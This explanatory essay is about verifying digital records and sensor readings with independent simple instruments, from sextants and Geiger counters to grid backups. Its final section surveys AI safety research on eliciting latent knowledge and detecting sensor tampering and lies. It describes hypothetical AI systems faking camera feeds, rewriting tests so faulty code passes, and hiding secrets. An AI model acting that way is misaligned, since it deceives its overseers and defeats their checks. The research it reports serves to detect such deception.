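The same method could work for other digital records if somebody keeps physical originals where the person who controls the database can't alter them. Suppose a land registry has two million digital titles and stores the signed paper deeds in a separate archive. The registry could publish a hash of its database, then roll dice to choose 299 titles and compare them with their deeds. If at least 1 percent of the titles were false, the chance that all 299 matched would be less than 5 percent.

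Auditing a sample protects the registry as a whole much better than it protects one landowner. A thief needs only one false title to steal a house, whereas changing the winner of an election usually takes many false votes. The chance that a sample of 299 includes that title is about one in 6,700. Owners therefore need to be able to check their own entries, as voters check their ballots, and to keep their own copies of the deeds.

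Archives are well suited to these audits as long as they keep the originals after scanning them. Computer logs are harder to audit this way. A printer in a locked room can record each event as it happens, and the printout, much like a published hash, would reveal later changes to the digital log. But an intruder who already controls the computer can make it print false entries, and nobody checks each entry as it is printed, the way a voter can check a paper ballot.

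Some measurements can also be checked later against physical evidence. A laboratory can keep half of a water sample and test it again, and an insurer can look for the muddy line that a flood left on a factory wall. But nobody can go back and measure the air at Charles de Gaulle airport on the evening of 15 April 2026. When a quantity leaves no such evidence, someone else has to observe it directly at the time.

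## Independent observation with simple instruments

A low-technology check tests a claim with tools simple enough for the checker to inspect and use without trusting a network or hidden software. For example, an insurer who doubts a river gauge can paint a scale on a bridge pillar and send someone to read it. The scale is less precise than the gauge and gives no readings when nobody is there to look, but an intruder in a database can't change it.

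The checker should be able to see every important part of the instrument. A painted scale and a hand-marked paper ballot meet this standard. A cheap handheld satellite receiver does not, because its owner can't inspect the software. It also accepts the same false signals as the receiver on a ship's bridge, so a good check should rely on a different physical principle from the source it tests.

Keeping instruments off networks makes large-scale falsification more laborious. Someone with a stolen password might alter 1,000 networked gauges in a minute, but would have to visit 1,000 bridges to alter the scales painted on them.

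The checker should also write down, before measuring, what reading would count against the claim. A navigator who already knows the satellite position may unconsciously favour a measurement that agrees with it, and someone who decides afterwards how much disagreement matters can explain away almost any discrepancy. It also helps to have many observers with different interests. Residents and foreign diplomats, for example, were not under the pressure that led officials in Xi'an to cheat.

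| Claim | Simple instrument | Rough precision | What the checker still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship is where its satellite receiver puts it | Sextant, watch and printed almanac | 1 to 2 nautical miles | The watch, the almanac and the observer's skill |
| The same, within sight of land | Magnetic compass and paper chart | About 160 metres at 5 nautical miles | The chart, and that no magnet is near the compass |
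| An asteroid is 15 million km away | Two small telescopes with cameras, 1,000 km apart | About 10 percent | The other observer, both clocks and the star catalogue |
| A river has reached a certain height | Painted scale | 1 or 2 cm | That nobody has moved the scale |
| The air temperature is 22°C | Glass thermometer in the shade | About half a degree | That the air around it is typical of the area |
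| Radiation is twice its normal level | Geiger counter | About 6 percent after 300 clicks | The calibration, and where the observer held the counter |

### Checking a ship's position by the stars

A sextant is a hand-held instrument with two mirrors and a curved scale. Navigators use it to measure the angle between a star and the horizon, called the star's height. At any moment, each star is directly overhead at one point on the Earth, where a navigator would measure a height of 90°. The height falls by one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) for each nautical mile (1,852 metres) between the navigator and that point, because sailors originally defined the nautical mile as one arcminute of the Earth's surface.

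To test a satellite position, the navigator calculates the height h that the star should have there:

sin h = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos L

Here φ is the latitude on the screen, δ is the latitude of the point beneath the star, and L is the difference in longitude between the two places. The almanac, a book of tables, gives the point beneath the star at any time in the year. Suppose the screen shows the ship at 26°N, near the Strait of Hormuz, and the star is overhead at 20°N, 30° of longitude to the west. The star's height should then be 61°48′. If the navigator measures 61°28′, the ship is 20 nautical miles farther from the point beneath the star than the screen shows.

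One star is not enough, because it has the same height above the horizon everywhere on a circle around the point directly beneath it, in this case with a radius of about 1,700 nautical miles. If the false position lay on the same circle as the real one, the measurement would match. A second star in a different direction would reveal the error.

The watch is a less obvious weakness, because many ships set their clocks by GPS. The Earth turns by one arcminute every four seconds, so a watch that is 40 seconds wrong shifts the calculated longitude by ten arcminutes, or ten nautical miles at the equator. A spoofer who moved the ship's longitude by ten arcminutes and its clock by 40 seconds in the right direction could make the sextant reading agree with the false position. A quartz watch that is always set independently of the ship's systems avoids this. Latitude is easier to check, because the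 Sun's greatest height around noon gives it without an accurate clock.

With a sextant and a clear horizon, an experienced navigator can usually fix a ship's position to within a mile or two, which is enough to expose the false positions that placed ships in the Gulf at an airport. It would not have exposed the spoof on the yacht *White Rose of Drachs*, which was only hundreds of metres off its route. A false drift of one knot would take two or three hours to exceed the sextant's error. Clouds can hide the stars, and navigators can usually see both stars and horizon only around dusk and dawn. Close to land, a compass bearing on a lighthouse is quicker and more precise. A one-degree error at five nautical miles shifts the plotted line by only about 160 metres.

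The US Navy largely stopped teaching celestial navigation and then brought some of it back. The Naval Academy cut its full course in the late 1990s, according to AP's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*. Arneson (2015), in *Charting a New Course*, dates the subject's removal from the academy to 2006, so some lessons probably continued until then. A Navy instructor quoted in Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation* said, "The problem is, there's no backup." The Navy restored the training for navigators of surface warships in 2011, according to Ocean Navigator, and classes at the academy resumed in 2015.

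AP gives the threat of cyberattacks as the reason. Arneson, a Navy public affairs officer, wrote that such threats were not the most likely cause of failure and mentioned electrical faults and satellite malfunctions. A navigator will notice a blank screen and get out the sextant, but will discover a plausible false position only by taking measurements routinely. The U.S. Naval Institute mentions this routine use of the stars to check GPS or the gyrocompass.

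The academy's new course included only three hours on navigating by the stars, mostly slides, homework and tests, although nearly 600 students also got some practice on summer cruises. Michigan Public (2016) quotes a 20-year-old student who had heard of the method but never expected to use it. Three hours is enough to explain the method, but measuring a star's height above the horizon to an arcminute from a rolling deck takes a lot of practice.

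### An asteroid that only the observatories can see

*Fake Apocalypse*, a question on a website about speculative science, imagines a villain who hacks the world's major telescopes so they show an asteroid on its way to destroy the Earth. The hoax ends when the asteroid should be visible to the naked eye or through simple telescopes that nobody can hack. The question is how large the asteroid should be, and how long the hoax could last if the villain controlled only a few dozen telescopes.

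To be convincing, the hacked observatories would have to publish where the asteroid will appear on the coming nights, and thousands of amateur astronomers could check those positions. If the asteroid would be bright enough for their telescopes and they see nothing there, the announcement is false. The villain might instead choose the position of a real object, such as a faint star or a distant, harmless asteroid, but amateurs could expose the hoax by measuring the object's distance.

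They can do this with parallax, the apparent shift of a nearby object against a distant background when someone looks at it from another place. Two observers photograph the object at the same moment and compare its position among the stars. If they are a distance B apart, at right angles to the line of sight, and the object is at distance d, the shift in arcseconds (sixtieths of an arcminute) is

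θ ≈ 206,265 × B/d

For observers 1,000 km apart, an object at the Moon's distance of 384,000 km shifts by about 9 arcminutes, nearly a third of the width of the full Moon. At a tenth of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, or 0.1 astronomical units (AU), the shift is about 14 arcseconds. A star would not visibly shift.

An amateur with a camera on a small telescope can measure a position to about one arcsecond, so two of them could find the distance of an object at 0.1 AU to within about 10 percent. At 1 AU, the object's apparent position differs by only 1.4 arcseconds between the two observers, so the result would be almost worthless. Their clocks also have to agree to within a few seconds, because an object at 0.1 AU traveling sideways at 10 km per second moves about 0.14 arcseconds across the sky every second.

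A single distance measurement doesn't show that the object will hit the Earth. An asteroid coming straight at us barely moves against the stars in its last few days, just as a ship on a collision course stays at the same compass bearing. An asteroid that will miss drifts sideways faster and faster. With positions from several nights, anyone can calculate the orbit on an ordinary computer.

The main difficulty is that most asteroids are too faint for amateurs until they are close. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where a higher number means a fainter object and five magnitudes are a factor of 100. The naked eye reaches about magnitude 6. A telescope with a 20 cm mirror reaches about 13 by eye and about 18 with a camera. For an asteroid in the part of the sky opposite the Sun, the magnitude is roughly

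m = 5 log₁₀(1,329/(D√p)) + 5 log₁₀(rd)

where D is the diameter in km, p is the share of sunlight it reflects, and r and d are its distances from the Sun and the Earth in AU. The table assumes that p is 0.14.

| Diameter | Magnitude at 1 AU | At 0.1 AU | At the Moon's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | 28 | 21 | 13 |
| 100 metres | 24 | 18 | 10 |
| 1 km | 19 | 13 | 5 |
| 10 km | 14 | 8 | 0 |

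If the asteroid is approaching at 20 km per second, an amateur with a 20 cm telescope and a camera could test the claim from about two months before impact for a 1 km asteroid, nine days before for a 100-metre one, and two days before for a 20-metre one. The villain would therefore do best to announce an impact many years away, or an asteroid coming from the direction of the Sun, where no telescope on the ground can see it. Amateurs could do little to check either claim for a long time. Checking would require large telescopes outside the villain's control, and there would be many of these if only a few dozen are hacked, or old images on disconnected disks that might already show a real asteroid.

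Hiding a real asteroid would be easier than inventing one, because people checking an announcement know where to point the telescope. Without an announcement, they would have to search about 41,000 square degrees of sky with cameras that typically cover about one square degree at a time.

### Outsiders who checked governments

Outsiders have checked several government claims about rockets, bombs and pollution. In February 1966 the Soviet probe Luna 9 landed on the Moon and began sending pictures. According to the National Space Centre, staff at Jodrell Bank, a British university observatory, noticed that the signal was in the format newspapers used to send photographs by radio. The Daily Express lent them a picture receiver, and they received the first image on 4 February (Science Museum Group, *First Photograph of the Moon Taken by Luna 9 Spacecraft*). Newspapers published it before the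 Soviet Union had released any pictures.

Jodrell Bank's reception was good evidence that a Soviet craft on the Moon was transmitting pictures. The observatory was foreign and had no reason to flatter Moscow, and nobody in Moscow could have retouched its prints. The prints were weaker evidence of what the surface looked like, because the staff had to guess their ratio of width to height and guessed wrong, according to Air & Space's *Scooping the Soviets*. The observatory's 76-metre dish was not a simple instrument, but the check was possible because Soviet engineers had used a format that any large newspaper could decode. Bernard Lovell, the director, said that Jodrell Bank on principle released whatever it received and that the Russians had "considerably benefited from this in the past", as quoted in Press' *More Luna Pictures* (1966).

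Later in 1966, a group at Kettering Grammar School in England announced the location of a secret Soviet launch site. Geoffrey Perry, who taught physics there, had set up a satellite tracking unit with Derek Slater, the head of chemistry and an amateur radio operator. Millard (2022) recounts the unit's history in *Geoffrey E. Perry MBE and the Kettering Grammar School Satellite Tracking Unit*. In March, Perry and Slater's students picked up signals from a new satellite, Cosmos 112, and plotted its orbit, which was tilted at an unusual angle to the equator (Time's *The Secret of Plesetsk*).

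A satellite's first orbit begins at its launch site, so the site must lie along that orbit's track on the map. One track narrows the location to a line, as a sighting of a single star does. In October the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 129 at a different angle, and its track crossed the earlier one south of Archangel. Perry announced the location in London on 3 November, according to Orbital Focus, a website about spaceflight. The Soviet Union did not officially acknowledge the site, Plesetsk, until 1983.

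The students could show where the satellites were launched from, but not what else was at Plesetsk. They were probably not the first outsiders to know about the site. The same website suggests that Western intelligence may have leaked the name. A paving stone in Kettering credits the school with beating NASA, which Orbital Focus calls a howler. The school contributed public evidence, which anyone with a suitable radio receiver could check by tracking the next launch.

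In July 1986, American scientists installed about a dozen seismic devices in Kazakhstan, near the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reports that this was the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site. A private group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, organised the project with strong Soviet support. One dispute was over whether Soviet tests had exceeded the agreed limit of 150 kilotons.

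Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from its magnitude, which rises by roughly 0.8 for each tenfold increase in yield. But some types of rock carry vibrations much better than others. If explosions of the same yield register magnitudes 0.4 higher at one site than at another, an analyst who overlooks the difference will overestimate the yield at the first site about threefold. Instruments near the site help measure that difference. Amramina and Pilipenko write that the project showed both governments that such monitoring worked, found that the allegations of Soviet violations were mistaken, and restarted stalled negotiations. However, the scientists were there with Soviet permission, and a few stations in Kazakhstan could not rule out a small test thousands of kilometres away.

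The US embassy in Beijing needed no such permission for its air monitor. It installed the monitor in 2008 to advise its own staff and then published hourly readings on Twitter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Embassy air quality data undercut China's own assessments* (2011). A Chinese official complained in 2009 that the readings caused "confusion". In 2012 a deputy environment minister said publishing them violated the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China to US embassy*.

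The embassy measured PM2.5, the finer particles, while Beijing's official index, according to Time, left them out and relied on larger ones. The two sets of figures could therefore conflict without either side having falsified anything, and the embassy's independent monitor exposed the omission. In October 2012 the city completed its own PM2.5 network, after what Watt (2012), in *Beijing to give clearer indication of air quality*, describes as pressure from the public and from the embassy's reports.

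Once both sides measured the same thing, their readings mostly agreed. Batterman, Xu and colleagues, in *Characteristics of PM2.5 Concentrations across Beijing during 2013-2015*, compared 689 daily averages and found a correlation of 0.895, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell in perfect proportion. This doesn't rule out falsification, because the correlation would be the same if officials had halved every reading. The difference in averages is a better test. The embassy's readings were 9.5 micrograms per cubic metre higher on average, in a city that averaged roughly 85, and the embassy's central location could explain a gap that small. An embassy spokesperson had warned that one monitor can't describe a whole city.

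After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, many people in Japan distrusted official radiation figures. Volunteers in the Safecast project measured radiation themselves with portable Geiger counters. CitizenScience.Asia's *What is SAFECAST* reports that post office workers attached counters to their delivery vehicles, that the project has collected over 100 million data points, and that specialists on both sides of the nuclear power debate consider it credible.

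A Geiger counter clicks at random moments, so a total of N clicks has a random error of about √N. If it clicks 30 times a minute, ten minutes give 300 clicks with an error of about 17, or 6 percent. That is precise enough to detect a doubling of radiation but not a rise of 2 percent. *Potential of Crowdsourcing Approach on Monitoring Radioactivity in Fukushima Prefecture* (Nursal, 2017) found a strong linear relationship between Safecast's crowdsourced readings and those of an official survey by car.

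The project therefore mostly confirmed the government's figures, as one of its leaders says in AFP's *'Citizen scientists' track radiation seven years after Fukushima* (2018). He adds that volunteers measured the places they cared about, such as schools and homes. Such confirmation is valuable because it gives people who distrust the government another reason to believe true figures. But volunteers assemble many of the counters by hand and may mount them badly. They also send the results to a central server, though anyone can copy the data, which makes later changes on that server easier to detect.

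### Manual and analogue backups on power grids

Operators of power grids and factories have to make decisions within minutes, so they need a simple check already in place. Andy Bochman of the US government's Idaho National Laboratory has proposed vibration sensors that have their own wiring and use no software. In *Giving Low-Tech, Industrial-Grade Cyber Defense Its Due* (Buntz, 2018), he agrees that such sensors could have blocked part of Stuxnet's attack on Iran's centrifuges. A sensor wired directly to an alarm or a shutdown switch would have bypassed the infected controllers, but somebody would have had to set it carefully because the centrifuges often failed without sabotage.

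The laboratory's method is to identify the few functions whose failure would be catastrophic, map every device and person involved in them, work out how an attacker could cause that failure, and add a physical or human barrier. It does not want to replace digital systems altogether. Stacey (2016), in *Statement of Mr. Brent J. Stacey*, told a US Senate subcommittee that determined attackers would get into digital systems, but that a large-scale return to manual control was "unfeasible". Digital control saves money and helps grids use renewable energy.

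Supporters of manual controls often point to Ukraine, where a cyberattack in December 2015 cut power to more than 225,000 people for several hours. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019) argues that the attack could have been worse, but Ukraine relied more on manual technology than most American power companies do. FERC (2017), the US energy regulator, cited the attack as a reason to study how companies could restore power without their usual digital monitoring. The attack is good evidence that manual controls help people recover from a blackout, but weaker evidence that simple instruments would expose false readings beforehand.

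US senators first introduced a bill based on the idea in 2016. The computer security analyst Dan Geer supported the 2017 version as a way to stop one failure from spreading through everything connected to it. Congress passed a version in December 2019 as part of a defence law. It required a two-year Department of Energy pilot programme to evaluate protections including "analog and nondigital control systems", according to the text at CustomsMobile. The law authorised $10 million for the programme and $1.5 million for a working group and reports. Participation was voluntary, and the law did not require companies to install analogue equipment.

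When demand on an electric grid exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current falls by nearly the same amount across the whole connected grid. An operator with a basic frequency meter can therefore check a screen that shows supply and demand in balance. Many power stations also respond to frequency without messages from a control room. At a common setting, a station raises its output by about 3 percent of its capacity when the frequency of a 60-hertz grid falls by 0.1 hertz.

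Frequency does not show which lines are overloaded, though. Guttromson, Donnelly and Trudnowski (2018), in *Widespread Loss of Communications in Grid Systems*, simulated power stations in the western United States whose output had drifted up to 15 percent from the plan while total supply still matched demand. Some lines and groups of lines were overloaded, even though a frequency meter would have shown nothing unusual. They recommend sending staff to all major substations in an emergency and contacting those staff and the power stations by telephone or radio. They conclude that the grid would also have to carry less power to stay reliable, and that running it permanently without communications is possible but too expensive to be practical.

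NATF, an American power industry group, studied how power companies could keep operating after losing both their main and backup control systems, an approach it called the "Spare Tire". Kauffman's *The 'MacGyver Project'* describes a related effort to preserve the handles that let workers open or close circuits by hand at a substation. Scott Aaronson, an industry executive, warns in it that an attacker might tamper with data to make operators doubt their sensors. Workers could still use the handles in that situation, but they would need a trustworthy meter to know whether to turn them.

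Governments have recently focused on disconnecting vital systems from other networks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its foreign partners advise operators to be able to cut these systems off completely, to test this regularly and to keep a printed copy of the plan. In the United States, the cybersecurity agency CISA has begun assessing whether some operators can work in isolation, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Disconnecting a system stops new commands from an outside attacker, but it doesn't remove malware or false calibrations already inside. It also creates new risks, according to the Australian guidance, such as missed software updates and infected memory sticks. Stuxnet probably entered the closed network at Natanz on a memory stick.

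### What an adversary can still do

Imprecise instruments can miss small falsifications. If a sextant is accurate to two nautical miles, a spoofer can still shift a ship's reported position by one without being detected. Whether that matters depends on how people use the reading. A one-mile error is harmless in the middle of an ocean but could wreck a ship near rocks. The weather bets in Paris depended on single degrees, so a small falsification could have paid as well as a large one. Averaging readings from many observers reduces random error, and the average of 100 independent readings is ten times as precise as one reading. But averaging does not remove an error that the readings share, such as when all 100 thermometers are on sunny balconies.

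The shortage of skilled people matters more when an adversary has one target than when it has many. Suppose only one ship in 100 takes a star sight on a given day. A spoofer who deceives 100 ships that day has a 63 percent chance of being discovered by at least one crew, while a spoofer who deceives a single ship has a 1 percent chance. A particularly valuable ship or power station therefore needs someone on duty who knows how to do the check and does it.

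Simple tools can also give false readings. A magnet under a compass will turn the needle, a hidden radioactive source will set off a Geiger counter, and a heater will raise the reading on a glass thermometer as easily as on the electronic one at Charles de Gaulle airport. These tricks generally require someone to be near each instrument, which limits how many people one adversary can deceive and increases the risk of getting caught. They still suit someone who needs to falsify only one reading.

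The hardest objection to answer is that most people would hear about the results through the same networks they were trying to check. In the asteroid hoax, the villain could post false sightings from 1,000 fake accounts, which together would be no better evidence than one. An amateur with a telescope can look for the asteroid directly, but everyone else has to decide whom to believe.

An observer can visit a local astronomy club and look through its telescope. Two observers in different countries can meet to agree on a time and a code word, then later exchange measurements by amateur radio. If they exchange hashes of their measurements first, neither can copy the other. These precautions take time, and they work only for things that people can observe from outside. A sextant or a Geiger counter can't check a claim about something only an AI system can observe, or a reading taken last year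 inside a locked building.

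## When an AI system controls the sensors or reports what they show

An AI system that runs a building or a power station may be able to change what the cameras and meters show, and people rely on those to check its work. It may also contain information about the situation that nobody watching the screens has. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, described this problem with a thought experiment about a diamond.

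### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a diamond kept in a building called the SmartVault, whose sensors and machinery can stop even very sophisticated robberies. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI system does it. One part of the system, the predictor, calculates what the camera will show after any given sequence of actions. Another part searches for a sequence whose predicted video people would rate highly.

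The owner wants the diamond to stay in the vault, but the search only looks for a video in which it appears to stay there. Trapping the robber would produce such a video, but so would replacing the diamond with a glass copy or feeding the camera a false picture. If producing a misleading video is easier than stopping the robber, the search may find that solution sooner, even if nobody programmed the system to deceive its owner.

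Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors would be sensible, but they don't want to rely on this. Comparing sensors works only if not too many of them are false, and a system that runs the whole building might be able to tamper with them all. They also think it would be dangerous for people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

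### Reporting what the model knows

If the predictor correctly calculates that the camera will show a diamond after a robber has taken the real one, its calculations must somehow account for the theft and the false picture. Christiano and colleagues say the predictor "knows" about the tampering in this sense. Eliciting latent knowledge means training a model to report what it knows, even when a person watching the camera would conclude something else.

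One way to try this is to add a component, called the reporter, that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can train it on simple scenes where they are sure of the answer. But this training could produce either a direct translator, which answers from the predictor's own information, or a human simulator, which answers with what a person would conclude from the video.

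| Scene | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | The diamond is there | There | There |
| A robber takes the diamond in full view | It has gone | Gone | Gone |
| A robber takes it and tapes a photograph over the lens | It has gone | Gone | Gone |
| A robber takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake | The diamond is there | Gone | There |

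The two reporters differ only on the scene in the last row, and people can't use scenes like that for training because they would label them wrongly. Mistakes in the training labels add to the problem by favoring the human simulator. If people label 1,000 scenes and get ten wrong, a human simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while a perfectly accurate direct translator matches only 990.

Christiano and colleagues considered having one person secretly tamper with the camera and then label the scene truthfully. That would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter could imitate a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of, and it would still miss tampering based on physics no person understands. AI assistants might teach people that physics, but explaining everything a large model has learned could take far more computing power than training it.

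Their standard is deliberately strict. One researcher proposes a training method, another looks for any conceivable case in which it fails, and a single plausible case is enough to reject it. In 2021 they hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. They count an answer y about a quantity Y as honest if

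P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible value y′

where o is what the system observes and P is the probability according to the system's own model of the world. An honest answer can therefore be false, and a dishonest one can be true. In one of their examples, an AI system answers questions about the weather from a station's readings. The station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If the system has learned about the fault and its other readings make wind more likely than not, "no wind" is a dishonest answer even if the day happens to be calm.

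The theorem concerns training that rewards a system only for its behaviour. It assumes that the people or programs judging the answers make no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions. If the training method doesn't favour one fully capable system over another, it may produce one that gives the answers the judges would accept instead of honest ones. If the judges instead make mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will give the answers they would accept.

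This rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonest systems are likely or rule out training methods that examine a system's internal calculations. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the AI system describe the world with the same set of quantities, which may not hold for very advanced systems. If it doesn't, it might not be clear what an honest answer would be.

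### Extra sensors, imagined sensors and new experiments

After the report came out, other researchers suggested ways to detect tampering. Paul Christiano considered four of them and described how each could fail. He stressed that he was claiming only that these failures were possible, and he did not estimate their probability.

One suggestion was to install extra cameras or microphones, never train the model to predict their readings, and show those readings to the people who label the scenes. Christiano worried that the reporter might learn to predict the extra readings anyway and then give the answer a person would reach from all the readings. It could do this without information about exactly which sensors existed, by allowing for any that might.

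A reader replied that developers control the training data, so they could train the system on records made before anyone installed the extra sensors. The reader also suggested training the reporter to give an extra sensor priority over the main camera, then always feeding it the same dull recording instead of that sensor's real readings. The system would then gain nothing by fooling the extra sensor. The reader called this idea half-baked, and it has an obvious gap, because a glass diamond made to fool the main camera might fool the extra one too.

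Another suggestion was to install many different sensors in random places and use their readings to train a model to predict what any described sensor would show. People could then ask it about thousands of sensors that don't exist. But every sensor in the training data existed, so the model's prediction might be meaningless if it can tell that a sensor doesn't. A system that finds and disables every sensor would also have disabled the imaginary one if it had existed, so a falsified reading could be the correct prediction. And sensors might not help at all against some kinds of tampering, for example if tiny machines had replaced everything in the room with convincing copies.

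A reader pointed out that nonsense from an imaginary sensor would at least be easy to notice, unlike the answers of a human simulator. The reader also proposed an experiment in which a robot arm disables a microphone, someone replaces it with an identical new one, and the researchers join the two recordings with a "tampering" signal in between. A model trained on many such recordings might learn to predict what a working microphone would hear. The objection in the same discussion was that the model might only learn to predict how researchers join the recordings.

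A third suggestion was to investigate afterwards, for instance by asking a second AI to design an experiment that would show the vault was empty. Christiano answered that the experiment could create false signs of tampering in an untouched vault. Comparing how many steps it takes to produce such signs could also fail, although revealing real tampering should be quicker than faking it. He imagined that after an AI system has spent 10N + 100 steps hiding a theft, revealing it takes N steps. Revealing the theft would then take ten steps after 200 steps of hiding, and 300 steps after 3,100. If someone can make an untouched vault look suspicious in 200 steps, it will seem less trustworthy than the vault where the theft took 3,100 steps to hide.

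The fourth suggestion was to recognise hidden tampering by its similarity to visible tampering, since both might begin with the same steps. Christiano objected that the two might not look alike. For example, an AI system could install a device that cuts its own power unless its next 50,000 actions follow a fixed plan. Any change to the plan would stop the tampering altogether, so no visible version of it would exist.

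Some readers doubted that every kind of tampering mattered. One asked why a tampered result is worse if people can never tell the difference and their own judgement is intact. The reply was that people still need to know some things for certain, such as that the people shown on camera discussing what to do are real. The same reader thought that protecting people's judgement and using extra sensors might be easier than solving the whole problem.

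That seems right for most present uses, because an owner who can walk into the vault and test the diamond doesn't need a theory of latent knowledge. Christiano's examples matter more for the systems he was trying to prepare for, which can act in ways no person can follow.

### Passing a test for the wrong reason

A false scene and a real one produce the same video for different reasons. Christiano hoped that software could detect this difference inside the predictor, even if nobody understood the tampering. To explore whether that might be impossible, he used an old test for prime numbers. The French mathematician Pierre de Fermat found that if n is prime and a is not a multiple of n, then

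aⁿ⁻¹ mod n = 1

For n = 15 and a = 2, this fails. The remainder when 2¹⁴ = 16,384 is divided by 15 is 4, so 15 can't be prime.

The number 561 passes the test for every a that shares no factor with it, even though it equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 happens to be a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, the numbers one less than each factor. By Fermat's rule, a² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, as does a¹⁰ when divided by 11 and a¹⁶ when divided by 17. So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by each of the three factors, and therefore when divided by 561.

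There are 1,229 primes up to 10,000 and only seven other numbers that pass in this way, so someone who tested numbers at random would hardly ever be misled. Adding a condition to the search can make it much less safe. The only numbers between 10 and 10,000 that pass and end in 5 are 1,105 and 2,465, and neither is prime. Similarly, random actions would almost never produce a convincing false scene in the vault, but a system that searches for actions with good-looking results might produce one.

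A better test shows that 561 isn't prime. When n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. But 2¹⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 561, and 67² = 4,489 leaves a remainder of 1. Mathematicians had known Fermat's test for centuries before they found fast, reliable tests of this kind in the 1970s. Christiano worries that training might likewise produce a predictor that gets the sensor readings right but contains no usable way to distinguish a real diamond from a false picture, in which case no question would elicit the truth.

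He knew of no example in which two clearly different causes gave the same result and no efficient method could tell them apart. Even so, he saw only about a 20 percent chance that a general rule holds that such causes can always be told apart efficiently, and that it is strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If there is no such rule, one fallback is to make sensors so hard to deceive that guarding the diamond is easier. He thought this might work for a long time, since even a successful human rebellion today could hardly avoid leaving traces, but he disliked depending on it.

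### A diamond in a computer program

Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, made a version of the vault that researchers could experiment on. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements so that the result looks good. A model that writes software might do this by altering the tests so that faulty code passes.

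In their best-known dataset, the vault is a list in a short Python program, and the diamond is an item in that list. Each program contains actions by a "robber" and a "protector", followed by three checks of the list's contents.

| What the program does | Is the diamond there? | Shiny enough? | Hard enough? | Name includes "Diamond"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the list alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
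| Removes the diamond | No | No | No | No |
| Replaces it with a hard rock | No | No | Yes | No |
| Replaces it with a hard rock and rewrites the other two checks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The researchers gave a language model 5,000 simple programs in which the checks were always right, and 20,000 others in which they might not be. About 8,000 of the 20,000 passed all three checks without tampering, and 2,000 passed because of it. The model learned to predict the results of the checks. The researchers then tried to use its internal calculations to distinguish the two kinds of passes, without telling it which were which.

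One method was to look for failed tampering. If a program passes some checks and fails others, as in the third row of the table, something has probably interfered with the checks. The researchers trained a small classifier to distinguish such programs from the simple, trusted ones, hoping that it would also recognise tampering that made every check pass. This method could fail in a case like Christiano's example of the device that cuts the power, because a failed attempt would leave no evidence of partial tampering.

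The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked an honest pass above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection 1. On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simplest ones. Roger and colleagues write in one place that those four came close to a classifier trained on the true answers, and in another that they did not. Looking for failed tampering worked best on a set of invented stories about AI systems with profit targets, but was still far from perfect.

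None of the new methods helped with the more realistic task of finding faulty computer functions that pass their tests. One such function is supposed to add two numbers but doubles the first instead. It passes if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, but gives 2 for 1 + 2.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models had between 350 million and seven billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), far fewer than today's leading systems. People also wrote the diamond programs' tampering actions by hand, so the experiments did not test a model that was trying to avoid detection.

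### Finding what models don't report

Later researchers mostly trained or prompted models to give false answers and then tried to detect those answers. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) used software to look for unusual patterns in the internal calculations of models trained to behave normally on some questions and oddly on others. The software sometimes separated the two kinds of behaviour very well, but its success varied a lot from model to model.

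In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to discover the secret was to write the opening words of the model's answer and let the model continue. Examining the model's internal calculations also helped, but less.

Asking a model whether it has lied can work well. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, asked models questions in neutral conditions, then pressured them to answer differently. When the researchers asked about the resulting lies, one large model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 on the same scale as Redwood's experiments. Training a smaller model to detect lies raised its score from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in the training. On new kinds, it scored only 0.70 to 0.75,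 hardly better than asking an untrained model.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, report testing four lie detectors on AI models. When they prompted models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. They also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs, and checked those beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. Three of the detectors did much worse on these models. The fourth, another AI that read the written reasoning, averaged 82 percent accuracy on lies and honest answers, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose beliefs could be read in that reasoning. The researchers conclude that current detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".

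If that detector catches 82 percent of lies and wrongly flags 18 percent of honest answers, its likelihood ratio is about 4.6. If one answer in 100 is a lie, a flagged answer has only about a 4 percent chance of being a lie. A flag could help investigators decide which answers to check, but it would be very weak evidence that a vault is empty.

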